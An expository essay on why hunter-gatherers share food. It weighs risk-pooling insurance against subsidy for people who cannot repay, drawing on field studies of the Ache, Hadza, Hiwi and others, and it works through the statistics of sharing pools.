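# Food sharing as insurance among foragers, and the support of people who cannot repay

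## What has to be explained when foragers share food?

Foragers are people who live mainly by hunting, gathering and fishing. They also share food, and they do so well beyond the ordinary business of parents feeding children: Gurven and Jaeggi (2015), in *Food Sharing*, a review of the research, call the practice ubiquitous among hunter-gatherers. It is most striking with large animals. A hunter who makes a big kill commonly gives most of it away, much of it to people outside his family. When the Ache of eastern Paraguay went on forest treks in the early 1980s, roughly 90 percent of their game went to members of other families, according to Gurven, Hill and Jakugi (2004), in *Why Do Foragers Share and Sharers Forage?*

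One explanation starts from the fact that hunting is a gamble. Hadza men in northern Tanzania hunt nearly every day, and Hawkes, O'Connell and Coxworth (2010), in *Family Provisioning Is Not the Only Reason Men Hunt*, put their success with large animals at one day in thirty. A man who gives meat away on his lucky day and eats other men's meat on the remaining days has a much steadier diet than his own bow could provide. Anthropologists call this risk pooling: combining harvests so that each person's consumption varies less than their own harvest. The same arrangement could carry a hunter through an illness or a broken leg. (There are rival explanations, for instance that people give because refusing is more trouble than the meat is worth.)

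Some recipients, however, never return as much as they get. Good Ache hunters consistently give more than they receive, as Gurven, Hill and colleagues (2000) note in *Food Transfers Among Hiwi Foragers of Venezuela*, so others in the band must consistently receive more than they give. In the Max Planck Institute for Social Anthropology's *The Food Sharing Debate*, a Siberian villager, Natasha Chuprina, describes giving meat to a relative, a single mother who did not hunt or fish: "We always know that she doesn't have any meat." Trading help in good times for help in bad times cannot be the whole reason for such gifts, and it seems an even weaker reason for feeding someone too old, sick or disabled ever to hunt or gather again. A theory of food sharing therefore has to explain why people who can get food share it with each other, and also why they feed people who can't.

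### Camps, storage and which foods people share

Foraging camps are small and move often. Kaplan, Hill and colleagues (1984), in *Food Sharing among Ache Hunter-Gatherers of Eastern Paraguay*, joined nine Ache treks with bands of 15 to 28 people, who moved camp every one to four days. Hawkes, O'Connell and Blurton Jones (2014), in *More Lessons from the Hadza about Men's Work*, describe Hadza groups of 25 to 75 people. *Evidence against the “anomalous-is-bad” stereotype in Hadza hunter gatherers*, a more recent paper, describes camps of 20 to 30 people that move every six to eight weeks. Chaudhary, Page and colleagues (2024), in *Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks*, studied camps of broadly similar size in the Philippines and the Congo. People there switched camps often, and campmates were on average not close relatives, so feeding kin cannot be the whole explanation for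 food sharing.

These camps keep almost no food in reserve. The Ache ate most of what they acquired within 24 hours. *The ecological and evolutionary energetics of hunter‐gatherer residential mobility* reports that drying and smoking have limited effect, and that in most environments mobile foragers can store food for only a few days. Social obligations also discourage storage. The anthropologist James Woodburn, who lived with the Hadza around 1960, thought that a man who preserved his meat would be wasting his effort, because his neighbours would ask for it once they had finished theirs and he could not decently refuse. Hadza hunters do know how to dry meat. Hawkes and colleagues describe them doing so in the 1980s at one camp, where they had taken 30 large animals in 47 days and could trade the surplus to farmers. Elsewhere, sharing meat with neighbours is said to be a hunter's way of storing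 it.

People share some foods more widely than others. On the Ache treks, Kaplan and colleagues weighed, counted or measured nearly all the food brought in and made some 5,500 records of who was eating and who had acquired the food. Men ate from their own kills about half as often as a random division would predict (50 records against an expected 108). A hunter's wife and children got no more of his meat than chance would predict. Honey was shared nearly as widely as meat. Fruit, insect larvae and other small collected foods were shared less widely. Women had gathered 39 percent of what they ate of these foods themselves, and had brought 59 percent of what they ate of the food from the mission settlement.

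The Hiwi of Venezuela show the same gradient, but they share with far fewer families. A Hiwi family kept 21 percent of its game at the first division, 45 percent of its fish and 84 percent of its roots. Each animal was shared with about five other families out of the 36 in the village. *Hunter-Gatherer Social Networks and Reproductive Success* reports that households in one BaYaka group in the Congo rainforest share 36.8 percent of their production with other households on average. This is far below the Ache figure of 90 percent for game, but it covers all foods. If people were pooling risk, we would expect them to share large, unpredictable items widely and small, dependable ones narrowly, but the main rival explanations predict the same pattern.

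### The peoples behind the evidence

Five of the peoples who recur in this research count as foragers. The Ache hunted and gathered full-time until the 1970s and now live on reservations in Paraguay, from which they go on treks. The Hiwi of the Venezuelan savanna got about 95 percent of their diet from wild foods in the 1980s but slept in one permanent village most nights. About 1,000 Hadza live around Lake Eyasi in Tanzania, and only some 300 of them still get most of their calories by foraging. The Agta are about 10,000 people in northeastern Luzon, in the Philippines. *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups* describes their mixture of spearfishing, hunting, gathering and farm labour, which differs greatly from camp to camp. The BaYaka hunt, fish and gather in the forests of the Congo Basin and trade some of what they get to farmers for manioc, a starchy root.

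The other three are forager-horticulturalists, who hunt and gather but also keep gardens. The Shiwiar number about 2,000 and live on the border of Ecuador and Peru. Sugiyama's *Implications of Pathology Risk and Disability Care for Human Life History Evolution* is about their injuries and illnesses before adulthood. The Yora live in Peru, and Sugiyama has studied what happens to a Yora village's food when its hunters fall ill. The Tsimane live in lowland Bolivia, and *Productivity loss associated with functional disability in a contemporary small-scale subsistence population* is about the food production they lose to physical impairment.

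Shiwiar women can dig manioc from their gardens on any morning, and Shiwiar hunters seldom come home with nothing. They therefore have less reason than the Hadza to pool food against day-to-day bad luck, and probably relatively more reason to pool it against being laid up for weeks. Being a forager is also a matter of degree. On the reservation the Ache now get most of their calories from crops, so "forager" describes them best when they are in the forest.

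### Insurance and subsidy

Suppose two equally good hunters succeed in alternate weeks, each time killing an animal with 20 kilograms of meat. If they eat alone, each has 20 kilograms one week and nothing the next. If they split every kill, each has 10 kilograms every week. Real luck is less orderly, but over a year each man can still expect to give about as much as he gets, and neither knows in advance who will come out slightly ahead. This is insurance, in which the lucky give to the unlucky, anyone could be either, and no one expects to be only a giver over time.

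Suppose the two hunters also share with a former hunter whose leg will never heal. Splitting the weekly animal three ways gives each person about 6.7 kilograms. Each of the two hunters still brings in an average of 10, so each gives up 3.3 kilograms a week, and the injured man will never be able to repay them, even when their hunts fail. He receives a subsidy, meaning a transfer to someone who produces less than they consume on average, with no expected repayment.

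The difference lies in what people expect. An onlooker cannot see it by watching the sharing, because a man with a bad leg gets the same cut from the same person whether he will be hunting next month or never hunt again. Need is temporary when someone cannot produce food but people expect this to end. It is chronic when someone cannot produce as much as they eat and people do not expect this to end.

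If the three men had agreed, while all of them could still hunt, to feed whichever of them got hurt, that promise would have been insurance, even against permanent injury, because any of them might have needed it. But once one man's leg is ruined, the other two know they will be the ones giving, and the food they give him from then on is a subsidy. Judging by the literature, I think the difficulty for any account of care based on insurance is whether self-interested people would keep feeding him.

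### Four people who are easy to confuse

The "weak" people whom foragers support are in very different positions. Insurance explains support for a hunter with a fever well, because his need is temporary. He fed others last month and will probably feed them again next month. The same explanation can apply when a hunter is unable to hunt for a fairly long time. Sugiyama mentions a Yora hunter who couldn't hunt for over a month because of an infected arm.

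An older adult may have no such need. According to research that Chaudhary and colleagues cite, Hadza grandmothers spend a lot of time foraging, and children tend to be healthier the more their grandmothers forage. A person who produces more food than they eat is a net producer, whatever their age. An old woman eating at another family's fire may look like a dependant while giving that family more food than she receives. Many old people do eventually stop being net producers, but showing this requires comparing the food they bring in with the food they eat.

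An adult disabled for life is in chronic need, like the third man above. But before his disability he hunted for years, other people ate what he caught, and he could have been party to a promise made while everyone was healthy.

A child born with a disability so severe that they will never feed themselves has no such past. Gurven and Jaeggi report that all foragers need feeding well into their late teens, but most of them grow up to produce food for somebody else. This child will not, and was never in a position to trade risks with anyone. The parents might have been, since two couples expecting babies could each fear having such a child and agree to help each other. But that agreement would insure the parents, and the child's food would depend on a bargain made by other people. Of the four cases, this is the one that insurance explains least, and we can learn almost nothing about it from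 evidence about hunters with fevers.

### How far the evidence reaches

Almost every measurement of forager sharing comes from people already changed by settlement and markets. The Ache are the clearest example. On treks lasting about two weeks, a family gave some food to every other family about 97 percent of the time. At the Arroyo Bandera reservation, the same people still gave away 90 percent of their game, but each item went to an average of three of the 23 possible families. Gurven and colleagues attribute the narrower sharing to steadier food, more possible recipients, and houses about 100 metres apart, which allow some privacy. They also found that the men who trek together tend to be those who already share at home, so the wide sharing on treks may partly reflect who chooses to travel together.

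Markets further complicate the explanation of food sharing. The Agta trade an estimated 28 percent of their foraged food by weight, mostly for rice. Markets also do not simply make people greedier. In a token-sharing experiment described in Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers* (2026), Hadza who knew more about market society accepted inequality more readily but were also less inclined to take from others when they themselves had more.

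Even the basic quantities depend on how they are measured. From fieldwork in the 1980s, Hawkes and colleagues estimated that a Hadza hunter's household got about 10 percent of a large animal. A second team, working two decades later, found that the household got 42 percent at the first division. But the first figure is a share of the live animal, and the second is a share of what reached camp, including skins. As a share of the meat weighed at hunters' households, the first team's 10 percent becomes 25 percent. In the second team's study, the hunter's household ate only an estimated 18 percent, because the family kept giving pieces away after the first division. Observers who stay in camp also miss what men eat while they are out, which Berbesque (2016) warns can distort both estimates of the total diet and the picture of who is hungry enough to ask for a share.

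The samples are also small. The Hiwi figures come from 37 days among 106 people and miss the peak of the root season. Sugiyama had injury histories for forty Shiwiar but could ask only seventeen how long they had been laid up. In *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation*, three of six Agta camps clearly reciprocated food sharing and three did not. The first three were more stable but also bigger, and six camps are too few to tell which difference mattered. Reasoning from the environment cannot fill these gaps either. *Quantifying the relationship between food sharing practices and socio-ecological variables* (Ahedo, Caro and colleagues, 2019) compared 22 small-scale societies in the Americas and Siberia and could not explain their different sharing customs by ecology, geography and economy alone.

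None of this is direct evidence about the past. Present-day foragers are modern people whose societies have also changed over millennia, and Chaudhary and colleagues reject the idea that they are "living fossils". They share a way of getting food with ancient foragers, so studying them is useful for testing how pooling works but much less useful for establishing what anybody did 50,000 years ago.

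Support for people in chronic need is harder to study. A camp of thirty may contain nobody disabled for life, so a study large enough to describe how people share meat can easily include no such case. The cases that fieldworkers do find are also biased, because anyone a camp stopped feeding is likely to have died before an anthropologist arrived. A count of living dependants will therefore tend to make support look more reliable than it was.

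## How much risk does pooling food remove?

Suppose two hunters take turns killing a 20-kilogram animal, one each week. Splitting each kill gives neither hunter more meat in total. It helps them only because an extra meal is worth more to a hungry person than to a full one. Gurven (2004), in *Reciprocal altruism and food sharing decisions among Hiwi and Ache hunter–gatherers*, represents this by raising the weight of food to a power below one, and uses the square root when analysing field data. On that scale, 20 kilograms one week and nothing the next are worth about 4.5 to each hunter, while 10 kilograms in both weeks are worth about 6.3, which is 41 percent more.

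The 41 percent is only an illustration because, as Gurven acknowledges, nobody had measured how quickly extra food loses value in any foraging group. Sharing evenly can also be the wrong goal. Two families that each need 8 kilograms to survive the week but have only 10 between them will both starve if they split it evenly. But when people are usually fed and sometimes hungry, a steadier diet is better. A wide variety of other organisms also respond to this kind of risk, some in sophisticated ways (Winterhalder, Lu and Tucker 1999).

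A hunter with plenty of meat loses little by giving some away, so he can gain from sharing even when repayment is doubtful. Suppose he has 10 kilograms, keeps 2.5 and gives 1.5 to each of five families. By the square-root measure, he loses about 1.6 units of value today. A 1.5-kilogram portion returned on a day when he has nothing is worth about 1.2 units, so he breaks even if each family has a 26 percent chance of repaying him. This calculation assumes that the portions come back on different days. If all five families succeed and repay him on the same day, each portion is worth less to him.

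### The arithmetic of a pool

Suppose n hunters share everything equally. Each man's daily harvest has a variance V, the usual statistical measure of how widely it swings around its average. The correlation r between two men's harvests is 0 if their luck is unrelated and 1 if they always succeed and fail together. The variance of the whole camp's harvest is then nV + n(n − 1)rV. Each man eats one nth of the harvest, which divides its variance by n squared:

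variance per person = V(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The formula comes from ordinary statistics. *Diet choice, risk, and food sharing in a stochastic environment* (Winterhalder 1986) applied this reasoning to foragers, and Gurven credits that paper for the idea of a correlation between foragers' harvests.

If the sharers' luck is unrelated, the variance falls to V/n. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is easier to picture because it is in kilograms. Ten sharers reduce it to 32 percent of what each would face alone. If their luck has a correlation of only 0.2, they reduce it to 53 percent, and no pool, however large, could bring it below 45 percent. The table gives these figures for several pool sizes, along with the chance that nobody in the pool kills anything on a given day, assuming unrelated luck.

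| Hunters in the pool | No meat, if each has a 40% chance | No meat, if each has a 4% chance | Variability left, r = 0 | Variability left, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 8% | 82% | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 66% | 32% | 53% |
| 30 | almost 0% | 29% | 18% | 48% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few partners. When hunters' luck is unrelated, going from one hunter to five removes more than half the variability, while going from ten to thirty removes another 14 percentage points. Extra partners also add work, since someone has to carry meat to them and check what they bring in. For these reasons, *The Behavioral Ecology of Food Sharing among North Siberian Foragers* predicts fairly small pools of regular partners wherever people share to even out supplies.

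The n in the formula is the number of hunters, who are only some of the people in a camp. Kaplan and colleagues counted an average of 9.6 men, 6.6 women and 9 children on the Ache treks, so the row for ten hunters is about right for an Ache band. A camp with thirty hunters would have perhaps eighty people, more than almost any forager camp in this literature.

Some correlation between hunters' returns is hard to avoid. McElreath and Koster (2013), in *Using Multilevel Models to Estimate Variation in Foraging Returns*, point out that bad weather affects every hunter on the same day, and that Ache men move through the forest in groups and sometimes call each other over to help with a chase. Men who hunt close together also scare off each other's prey.

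Janssen and Hill (2014), in *The Effect of Landscape Patterns on Foraging Strategies of Hunter-Gatherers*, built these effects into a computer simulation based on the animals and vegetation of the Ache's forest. Simulated hunters who did not cooperate got no meat on 53 percent of days and averaged 2.99 kilograms per hunter per day. When they hunted as the Ache do, staying within a few hundred metres of each other and helping with each other's prey, days without meat fell to 4 percent, while the average dropped by only about 5 percent, to 2.83 kilograms. If 53 percent is each man's own failure rate, though, seven hunters with unrelated luck should have gone without meat on only about 1 percent of days. The best seven-man strategy left them without meat on 5 percent, presumably because men hunting side by side often fail on the same days. A fuller account of the model, *Benefits of Grouping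 and Cooperative Hunting Among Ache Hunter-Gatherers* (2014), gives seven or eight hunters as the best band size.

### How often do hunters succeed?

Published hunting success rates vary a good deal, even for the same group. Gurven and Hill (2009), in *Why Do Men Hunt?*, report that Ache hunters make kills 50 percent of the time, the Hiwi 44 percent, the !Kung of southern Africa 27 percent, and the Hadza, when hunting large game, 4 percent. In an earlier paper, Gurven put the Ache at 60 percent and the Hiwi at 35. McElreath and Koster analysed 14,358 Ache hunts recorded between 1980 and 2007 and found that men brought something home from 48 percent of them.

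Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Gurven's percentages apply only to days when a man goes out, and men at the Ache reservation and the Hiwi village went out on 10 to 40 percent of days. An Ache man on the reservation would therefore have brought home foraged food on about 6 to 24 percent of all days. The figure of 48 percent is an average over hunts, and half of the 147 men account for 95 percent of the hunts, so it mostly describes men who hunted often. A successful hunt could also yield very little meat. The harvests ranged from 40 grams to 191 kilograms, with a median of 5 kilograms.

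The Hadza rate is low because the men choose to hunt large animals. Hawkes and colleagues counted only these, including scavenged carcasses, over 2,072 hunter-days. When they had some of the same men hunt and trap small game for 102 hunter-days, the men succeeded on one day in three.

A low success rate limits how steady pooling can make the food supply. If all kills were the same size, sixteen hunters who each had a 4 percent chance of success and pooled everything would have a supply as erratic, relative to its average, as that of one man hunting alone with a 40 percent chance. Pooling among the same number of hunters removes the same fraction of the variability at either success rate, but the Hadza have far more variability to begin with. Their big game supplied an average of 0.7 kilograms (live weight) per person per day, which is plenty, but it came from infrequent, very large kills.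 Even a Hadza camp that shares perfectly must get through many days on roots, berries and honey, while sharing among ten Ache men comes close to guaranteeing some meat every day.

Bad luck can also last longer than a few days. *Simulating the Evolution of the Human Family* cites research by Hill and Hurtado, which found that the meat an Ache hunter brought in over 90 days often varied greatly because of illness, injury or luck. For a man who hunts regularly and succeeds half the time, day-to-day luck should mostly average out over three months, so illness and injury probably explain much of the variation. The formula applies to these misfortunes too. One man's broken leg hardly affects his neighbour's chance of breaking one, but an infection can spread through the camp and lay up half the hunters at once, so pooling protects much less against it.

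### Do people pool more when luck matters more?

This arithmetic shows that pooling would be useful, but not that people share for that reason. Kaplan, Hill and colleagues (1985), in *Food Sharing Among Ache Foragers*, made an early attempt to find out, using records from the forest treks. Families kept about 30 percent of the palm starch they collected, far more than they kept of their game. One of the study's measures captured how much different families' harvests rose and fell at different times, as Koster explains in *An Extended Comment on the Analysis of Risk-Sensitive Foraging Among the Aché*, correcting a later misreading. This is the right thing to measure, because families gain nothing by pooling a food that they all find on the same day.

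Kaplan and Hill compared five explanations: favouring relatives, reciprocity over time, tolerated theft (letting others take food because resisting is not worth the trouble), rewarding people who helped to get the food, and conserving resources. Some people consistently produced more than others, which suggested to Kaplan and Hill that any reciprocity was not completely balanced. The records for meat and honey fitted both reciprocity and tolerated theft, with some qualifications.

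A laboratory experiment can remove the threat that a hungry neighbour will take food. In *Risk and the Evolution of Human Exchange* (Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues, 2012), volunteers foraged and ate in a virtual world with a choice of two patches. One gave a high average harvest that varied a lot, the other a low average harvest that varied little. Players could transfer food to each other, but nobody enforced their deals. They rarely shared after foraging in the steady patch, but among those who used the variable patch, sharing rose sharply as the sessions went on.

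The growth over time suggests that players learned to rely on one another without being told to, as the insurance explanation would predict. But the variable patch also yielded more on average, and people may share more when they have more, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variability. Results from a virtual world also may not apply to people who live by hunting. Howe, Murphy and colleagues (2016), in *Indirect Reciprocity, Resource Sharing, and Environmental Risk*, partly addressed this by running a related game in villages on Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula, with people who live partly off wild resources. The game exposed each player to individual bad luck and then let players share. Their choices were consistent with a local norm of helping the needy and with indirect reciprocity, in which people who help others get help from third parties.

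### Debts or needs?

A pool also needs a rule for who gives to whom. Maasai herders in East Africa use at least two. Under *esile*, which means "debt", a man who receives an animal must later return one at least as valuable, and his heirs inherit the debt if he dies first. Under *osotua*, which means "umbilical cord", a man asks only if he is in need and only for what he needs, and his partner gives if he can do so without endangering his own herd. This kind of gift, called a need-based transfer, creates no debt.

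*Cooperation in an Uncertain World* (Aktipis, de Aguiar and colleagues, 2016) simulated need-based and account-keeping sharing between pairs of herding families. Each family started with 70 animals and needed at least 64 to support itself. Herds grew by an average of 3.4 percent a year, up to a limit of 600, and occasionally lost animals to drought or disease. Under either rule, a family asked for help when its herd fell below 64. In the need-based version, the partner gave whatever was asked as long as it kept at least 64 animals itself. In the account-keeping version, the partner refused if an earlier debt was still unpaid, and never gave more than a set amount of credit.

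Need-based pairs kept their herds going longest, followed by account-keeping pairs and then pairs that exchanged nothing. Account-keeping probably did worse than need-based giving because a family hit by two droughts in a row still owes for the first when it needs help with the second. The survival times of partners' herds were also more closely correlated with need-based giving (0.54) than with account-keeping (0.40) or no exchange (about zero). Wealth was more equal too, with a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, of 0.42 with need-based giving, 0.52 with account-keeping and 0.58 without transfers.

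Need-based giving helped most when a disaster killed 20 to 30 percent of a herd and struck in 5 to 10 percent of years. The rule made no difference when disasters were so mild that every herd survived or so severe that every herd died. Neither rule consistently beat having no exchange unless partners gave at least 80 percent of the times they were asked and were able to give. Explaining what would keep self-interested partners that reliable is a harder problem. If people can foresee their needs, keeping accounts works well enough. In an example from Aktipis and colleagues, a person who is always short on Tuesdays could simply trade with one who is always short on Fridays.

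Unlike meat, cattle breed and can be kept for years. The simulation is still useful for thinking about foragers because it shows that a pool can work better when nobody tracks who owes what. But both simulated families had the same prospects. If one family's animals never bred, it could keep asking under the need-based rule, and its partner would keep giving until the partner's herd fell to 64.

### Storing food, eating more widely and moving camp

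Storage is an alternative to pooling that reduces risk in much the same way, but across days instead of people. A hunter who could spread his meat evenly over ten days would smooth his diet about as much as one who shared with nine others each day. Mobile foragers can seldom keep meat that long. Where they can, stored food protects them during a week of rain when every hunter fails and sharing within the camp would not help.

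A forager can also take smaller, more dependable foods. Hadza men got about 1,500 calories an hour from hunting large animals and between 375 and 1,170 from small game and trapping, according to figures that Gurven and Hill collected. *Hunting income patterns among the Hadza* (1991) reports that hunters would lower their average returns if they also pursued small animals. Hawkes and colleagues reply that a hunter's own family would do better from small game because it keeps more of it. But a steadier catch means less food for the camp as a whole. Hill, Kaplan and colleagues suggest in *Foraging Decisions Among Aché Hunter-Gatherers* (1987) that bands that share widely and include several adult foragers may not need to change what they hunt or gather to avoid days without food.

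Moving camp deals with a shortage that affects everyone in the camp because, unlike pooling, moving to a better place raises the average catch. In Janssen and Hill's simulation, the direction a band moved made little difference when game was spread evenly, as it roughly is in the Ache's forest. When game was concentrated in a few large patches, the best strategy was to head for good patches and stay until the average catch fell below 2.5 kilograms. Hunters who did this averaged 3.84 kilograms a day and had no meat on 3 percent of days, compared with 2.67 kilograms and 12.5 percent for those who kept to the Ache habit of moving every day.

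### Luck evens out, but a lower average does not

Pooling redistributes a group's food without changing the total, as long as people work as hard and use the same methods as before. Each member of an equal pool can then expect to eat the average of what all the members produce. A hunter whose own average is permanently lower than this can expect to get more than he gives, by the same amount every day, however many people share.

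Among 25 Ache men whom Hill and colleagues observed on more than ten days each, returns ranged from 446 to 2,124 calories an hour. Some of that gap was luck, but men who did well in 1980 also tended to do well in 1982. Age made a bigger difference. Men aged 21 to 59 brought in an average of 9,240 calories a day, and men aged 60 to 75 brought in 797, though the second figure rests on only 42 days of observation.

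Suppose nine men who average 9,240 calories a day pool their food equally with one man who averages 800. Each of the ten can then expect 8,396 calories a day. The nine give up an average of 844 calories each, and the tenth receives about 7,600 more than he produces. Sharing subsidizes him, but it also insures all ten against bad luck, because on any particular day he might make the only kill and feed everyone.

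At first, it can be hard to tell whether a hunter is unlucky or has become less able. McElreath and Koster found that as Ache hunters age, they fail much more often, but the size of their successful harvests falls far less steeply, so their decline looks much like a run of bad luck. An able hunter with a 4 percent chance of a kill each day has a 29 percent chance of getting nothing in 30 days of hunting, so his neighbours would learn little from one empty month. An able hunter who succeeds half the time would almost never have such a month, so the Ache should notice much sooner than the Hadza when someone can no longer hunt.

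Over a long enough period, a hunter's lower average can be distinguished from bad luck anywhere. If each day's luck is independent, the typical imbalance that luck creates between two equal hunters is only about ten times as large after a hundred days as after one, while the imbalance from a lower average is a hundred times as large. Adding sharers doesn't stop the imbalance from a lower average from growing, but it reduces how much each sharer contributes. With nineteen able men in the pool instead of nine, each would give up about 422 calories a day to feed the man who brings in 797.

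## Do foragers share the way insurers would?

Sharing can protect people from hunger even if nobody shares for that purpose. A hunter might give meat away because his neighbours pester him, because they are his cousins, or because he likes to be admired. If other hunters do the same, everyone's diet becomes steadier, just as if they had agreed to insure one another. To find out why people share, researchers therefore have to look at who gives what to whom.

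If people give food so that others will feed them on days when they find little, they should share the foods with the most erratic supply most widely. Each family should also get more from families it has given more to. And anyone who could give but keeps taking without giving should eventually lose their share, since an insurer doesn't cover people who never pay premiums.

*To give and to give not* (Gurven 2004), a review of the field, describes three alternatives to this kind of reciprocity as explanations for sharing. One is that people feed their relatives because relatives carry copies of the same genes. Under Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, natural selection favors such a gift when rB > C, where B is the benefit to the recipient, C is the loss to the giver, and r is their relatedness, which is 0.5 for a child and 0.125 for a first cousin. A gift to a first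 cousin must therefore benefit the cousin more than eight times as much as it harms the giver. When Gurven wrote, no study of human food sharing had measured B or C.

Another rival explanation is tolerated scrounging, or tolerated theft, in which the owner gives up food that isn't worth defending. A hungry neighbour will try harder to get a kilogram of meat than a hunter who has eaten his fill will try to keep it. The remaining rival is costly signalling, in which a hunter gives food to advertise his skill or goodwill in a way that is hard to fake. His reward is allies, deference or sexual partners, and it need not come from the people who ate the meat.

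| | Reciprocity | Giving to kin | Tolerated scrounging | Costly signalling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foods shared most widely | Large, erratic ones | Whatever relatives need | Large, erratic ones | Large ones that are hard to get |
| Who gets them | People likely to give back | Relatives | The hungry and the persistent | Anyone whose opinion counts |
| Must the giver control the shares? | Yes | Yes | No | Not always |
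| An able person who never gives | Loses their share | Still eats with relatives | Still eats | Still eats, but wins no admirers |

Because three of the four accounts predict wide sharing of big game, the other rows matter more.

### Does giving track receiving?

Gurven tested reciprocity with records from the Hiwi village and the Ache reservation. For each pair of families, he compared what the first gave the second with what the second gave the first. On his scale, 1 means one amount perfectly predicts the other, and 0 means they are unrelated. Relatives and neighbours may give to each other for reasons other than reciprocity, so he adjusted for kinship and the distance between houses. The table shows the adjusted results by weight and by value, on his square-root scale. An asterisk marks figures too small to distinguish from zero.

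| Food | By weight | By value |
|---|---|---|
| Hiwi: meat | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Hiwi: fish | 0.16* | 0.33 |
| Hiwi: roots, fruit and other foods | 0.08* | 0.07* |
| Ache: forest foods | 0.04* | 0.23 |
| Ache: garden crops | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Ache: shop-bought foods | 0.48 | 0.34 |

Food sharing among the Hiwi looks like insurance. Families that gave meat got meat back, but there was no measurable repayment of roots and fruit, which are easy to predict and are found by most families at the same time. The Ache showed nearly the reverse pattern, with repayment clearest for food from shops and weakest for food from the forest, the riskiest food they eat.

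One reason, Gurven (2006) suggests in *The Evolution of Contingent Cooperation*, is that someone who walks to a field or a shop may as well bring back enough for several families, and another family can go next time. This reciprocity saves walking but does little to reduce risk.

People shared unpredictable foods a little more generously. Gurven and his colleague Kim Hill scored each food from 0 to 32 based on how unpredictable it was to find and catch, and how much people's lucky days differed. For packages of equal size, moving from the lowest score to the highest would raise the portion given to other families by about 12 percentage points among the Hiwi and 15 among the Ache.

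Giving and receiving could be linked over several months without anyone giving because they had received. Gurven's 2006 study therefore split the Ache records into two periods, one of about five weeks and one of six, and checked whether what one family gave in the first predicted what the other gave back in the second. Across all foods, the link fell from 0.21 to 0.10 by weight, and from 0.51 to 0.26 by number of gifts. For shop-bought food by weight, it disappeared. The test is crude, because families could have returned many gifts within a single period.

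Weak repayment doesn't rule out reciprocity, because a hunter loses so little by giving away surplus meat. But this also makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any positive link between giving and receiving is compatible with it.

An insurer also has to worry that people who know they are covered will stop trying, a problem economists call moral hazard. A forager's neighbours can't easily detect this from his harvests, because even a hardworking Hiwi hunter usually comes home with nothing. One solution is to reward work instead of results. Hiwi families that spent more hours foraging got more food from others, even after Gurven adjusted for family size and how much food each family produced. He found no such link among the Ache, but he had measured only the men's foraging, and game supplied less than a tenth of the calories on the reservation.

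According to Gurven and Hill, the Ache say openly on forest treks that a man must at least try to kill something if he wants a share, and they warn teenage boys that they won't be fed if they don't hunt. Men who neither hunt nor help are generally not welcome on later treks. Yet Gurven reports no cases of people refusing to work. The threat may be so effective that nobody tests it, or people might not carry it out if someone did. As a result, there is very little evidence on what happens to people who could contribute but don't, the case in which insurance differs most clearly from scrounging.

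### Repayment elsewhere, and in other primates

Among several other peoples Gurven and Hill list, including the Yanomamo of the Amazon and the Dolgan and Nganasan of Siberia, families that give more meat to a particular family also get more from it. Crittenden and Zes (2015), in *Food Sharing among Hadza Hunter-Gatherer Children*, also found reciprocity in most of the pairs of children who shared, whether or not the children were related.

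Jaeggi and Gurven extend the comparison to other primates in *Natural Cooperators*. Adults give food to the young in about half of all primate species, and adults share with one another only in species that also feed their young. Jaeggi and Gurven cite a meta-analysis that pooled earlier studies of humans and other primates. It found a clear link between giving and receiving, about as strong as the effects of kinship and of scrounging.

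This is good evidence for reciprocity but weaker evidence for insurance. Other primates produce little food together and depend far less than humans on what their companions catch. If they also give more to those who give more to them, the same pattern in humans doesn't by itself show that people share to survive bad luck. Food can also be exchanged for other things. Male savannah baboons, for example, share meat with the females they are currently mating with but not with other females.

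### The dispute over Hadza meat

The best-known evidence against the insurance explanation comes from the Hadza. Hawkes, O'Connell and Blurton Jones reported in *Hadza meat sharing* (2001) that hunters who supplied others with more meat from large animals did not get more back. This did not fit what the researchers expected of people trading meat now for meat later. They suggested that a man hunts big game partly to become a desirable neighbour.

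Hawkes and colleagues also doubted that a Hadza hunter could run an insurance scheme even if he wanted to. News of a kill spreads by word of mouth, and circling vultures show where it is. Men, women and children walk out to the carcass, where they argue over the shares and often ask, "Where's mine?" Hawkes and colleagues compare this to taking from public property. A hunter who can't decide who gets his meat can't use it to reward people who have fed him or punish people who haven't.

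Gurven and Hill replied that comparing a man's total giving with his total receiving is the wrong test, because reciprocity is between particular partners. When Gurven reanalysed the Hadza records pair by pair, he found a link between giving and receiving. The two also pointed out that the hunter's household got an average of 29.9 kilograms per kill from the largest animals, against 13.5 for other households, so the hunter seemed to have some say over the meat.

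In their rejoinder, Hawkes and colleagues argued that the link between giving and receiving within pairs came from how they had collected the data. If every hunter makes a kill once in 20 days and everyone in camp takes an equal share, two men observed together for 100 days will each be recorded taking meat from about five of the other's kills. Two men observed together for 20 days will each be recorded taking meat from about one. Giving and receiving would be perfectly correlated across such pairs, although nobody had repaid anybody.

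Only 15 pairs of Hadza men had each been present when the other killed a large animal, and the link depended on two of those pairs. Both included the man with whom the anthropologists had camped most often, and his partners were the two most successful hunters. Statistical models that included repayment fitted the data better when the most extreme pair was kept, but the number of days observed explained the pattern best once that pair was removed. Gurven and Hill mention an unpublished analysis that accounted for which hunters were present and still found a strong link, but 15 pairs are too few to settle the question.

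The same problem could affect the Hiwi results, because the anthropologists there recorded more from families who lived near them. Gurven partly corrected for this by using the percentage of each family's food that went to each other family. On that measure, the adjusted figure for meat falls from 0.69 to 0.37, which is still a clear link.

Researchers disagree about what a hunter gains from meat that other people eat. Hawkes and colleagues calculate that an hour of extracting palm starch brings an Ache man's family about 300 calories, while an hour of hunting brings it only 67 to 91. The two activities yield similar amounts, but the family keeps much more of the starch. If men wanted to feed their families, extracting starch would seem to be the better choice.

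Gurven and Hill reject this calculation's assumption that meat given to others is lost. If other hunters would feed a man's family whether or not he hunted, the meat he gives away brings his family nothing, and he must be hunting for some other reason. If they would stop feeding his family when he stopped hunting, his gifts keep his family in the pool. The answer depends on what happens when an able man stops contributing, and the Ache records include no such case.

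### Do hunters give to be admired?

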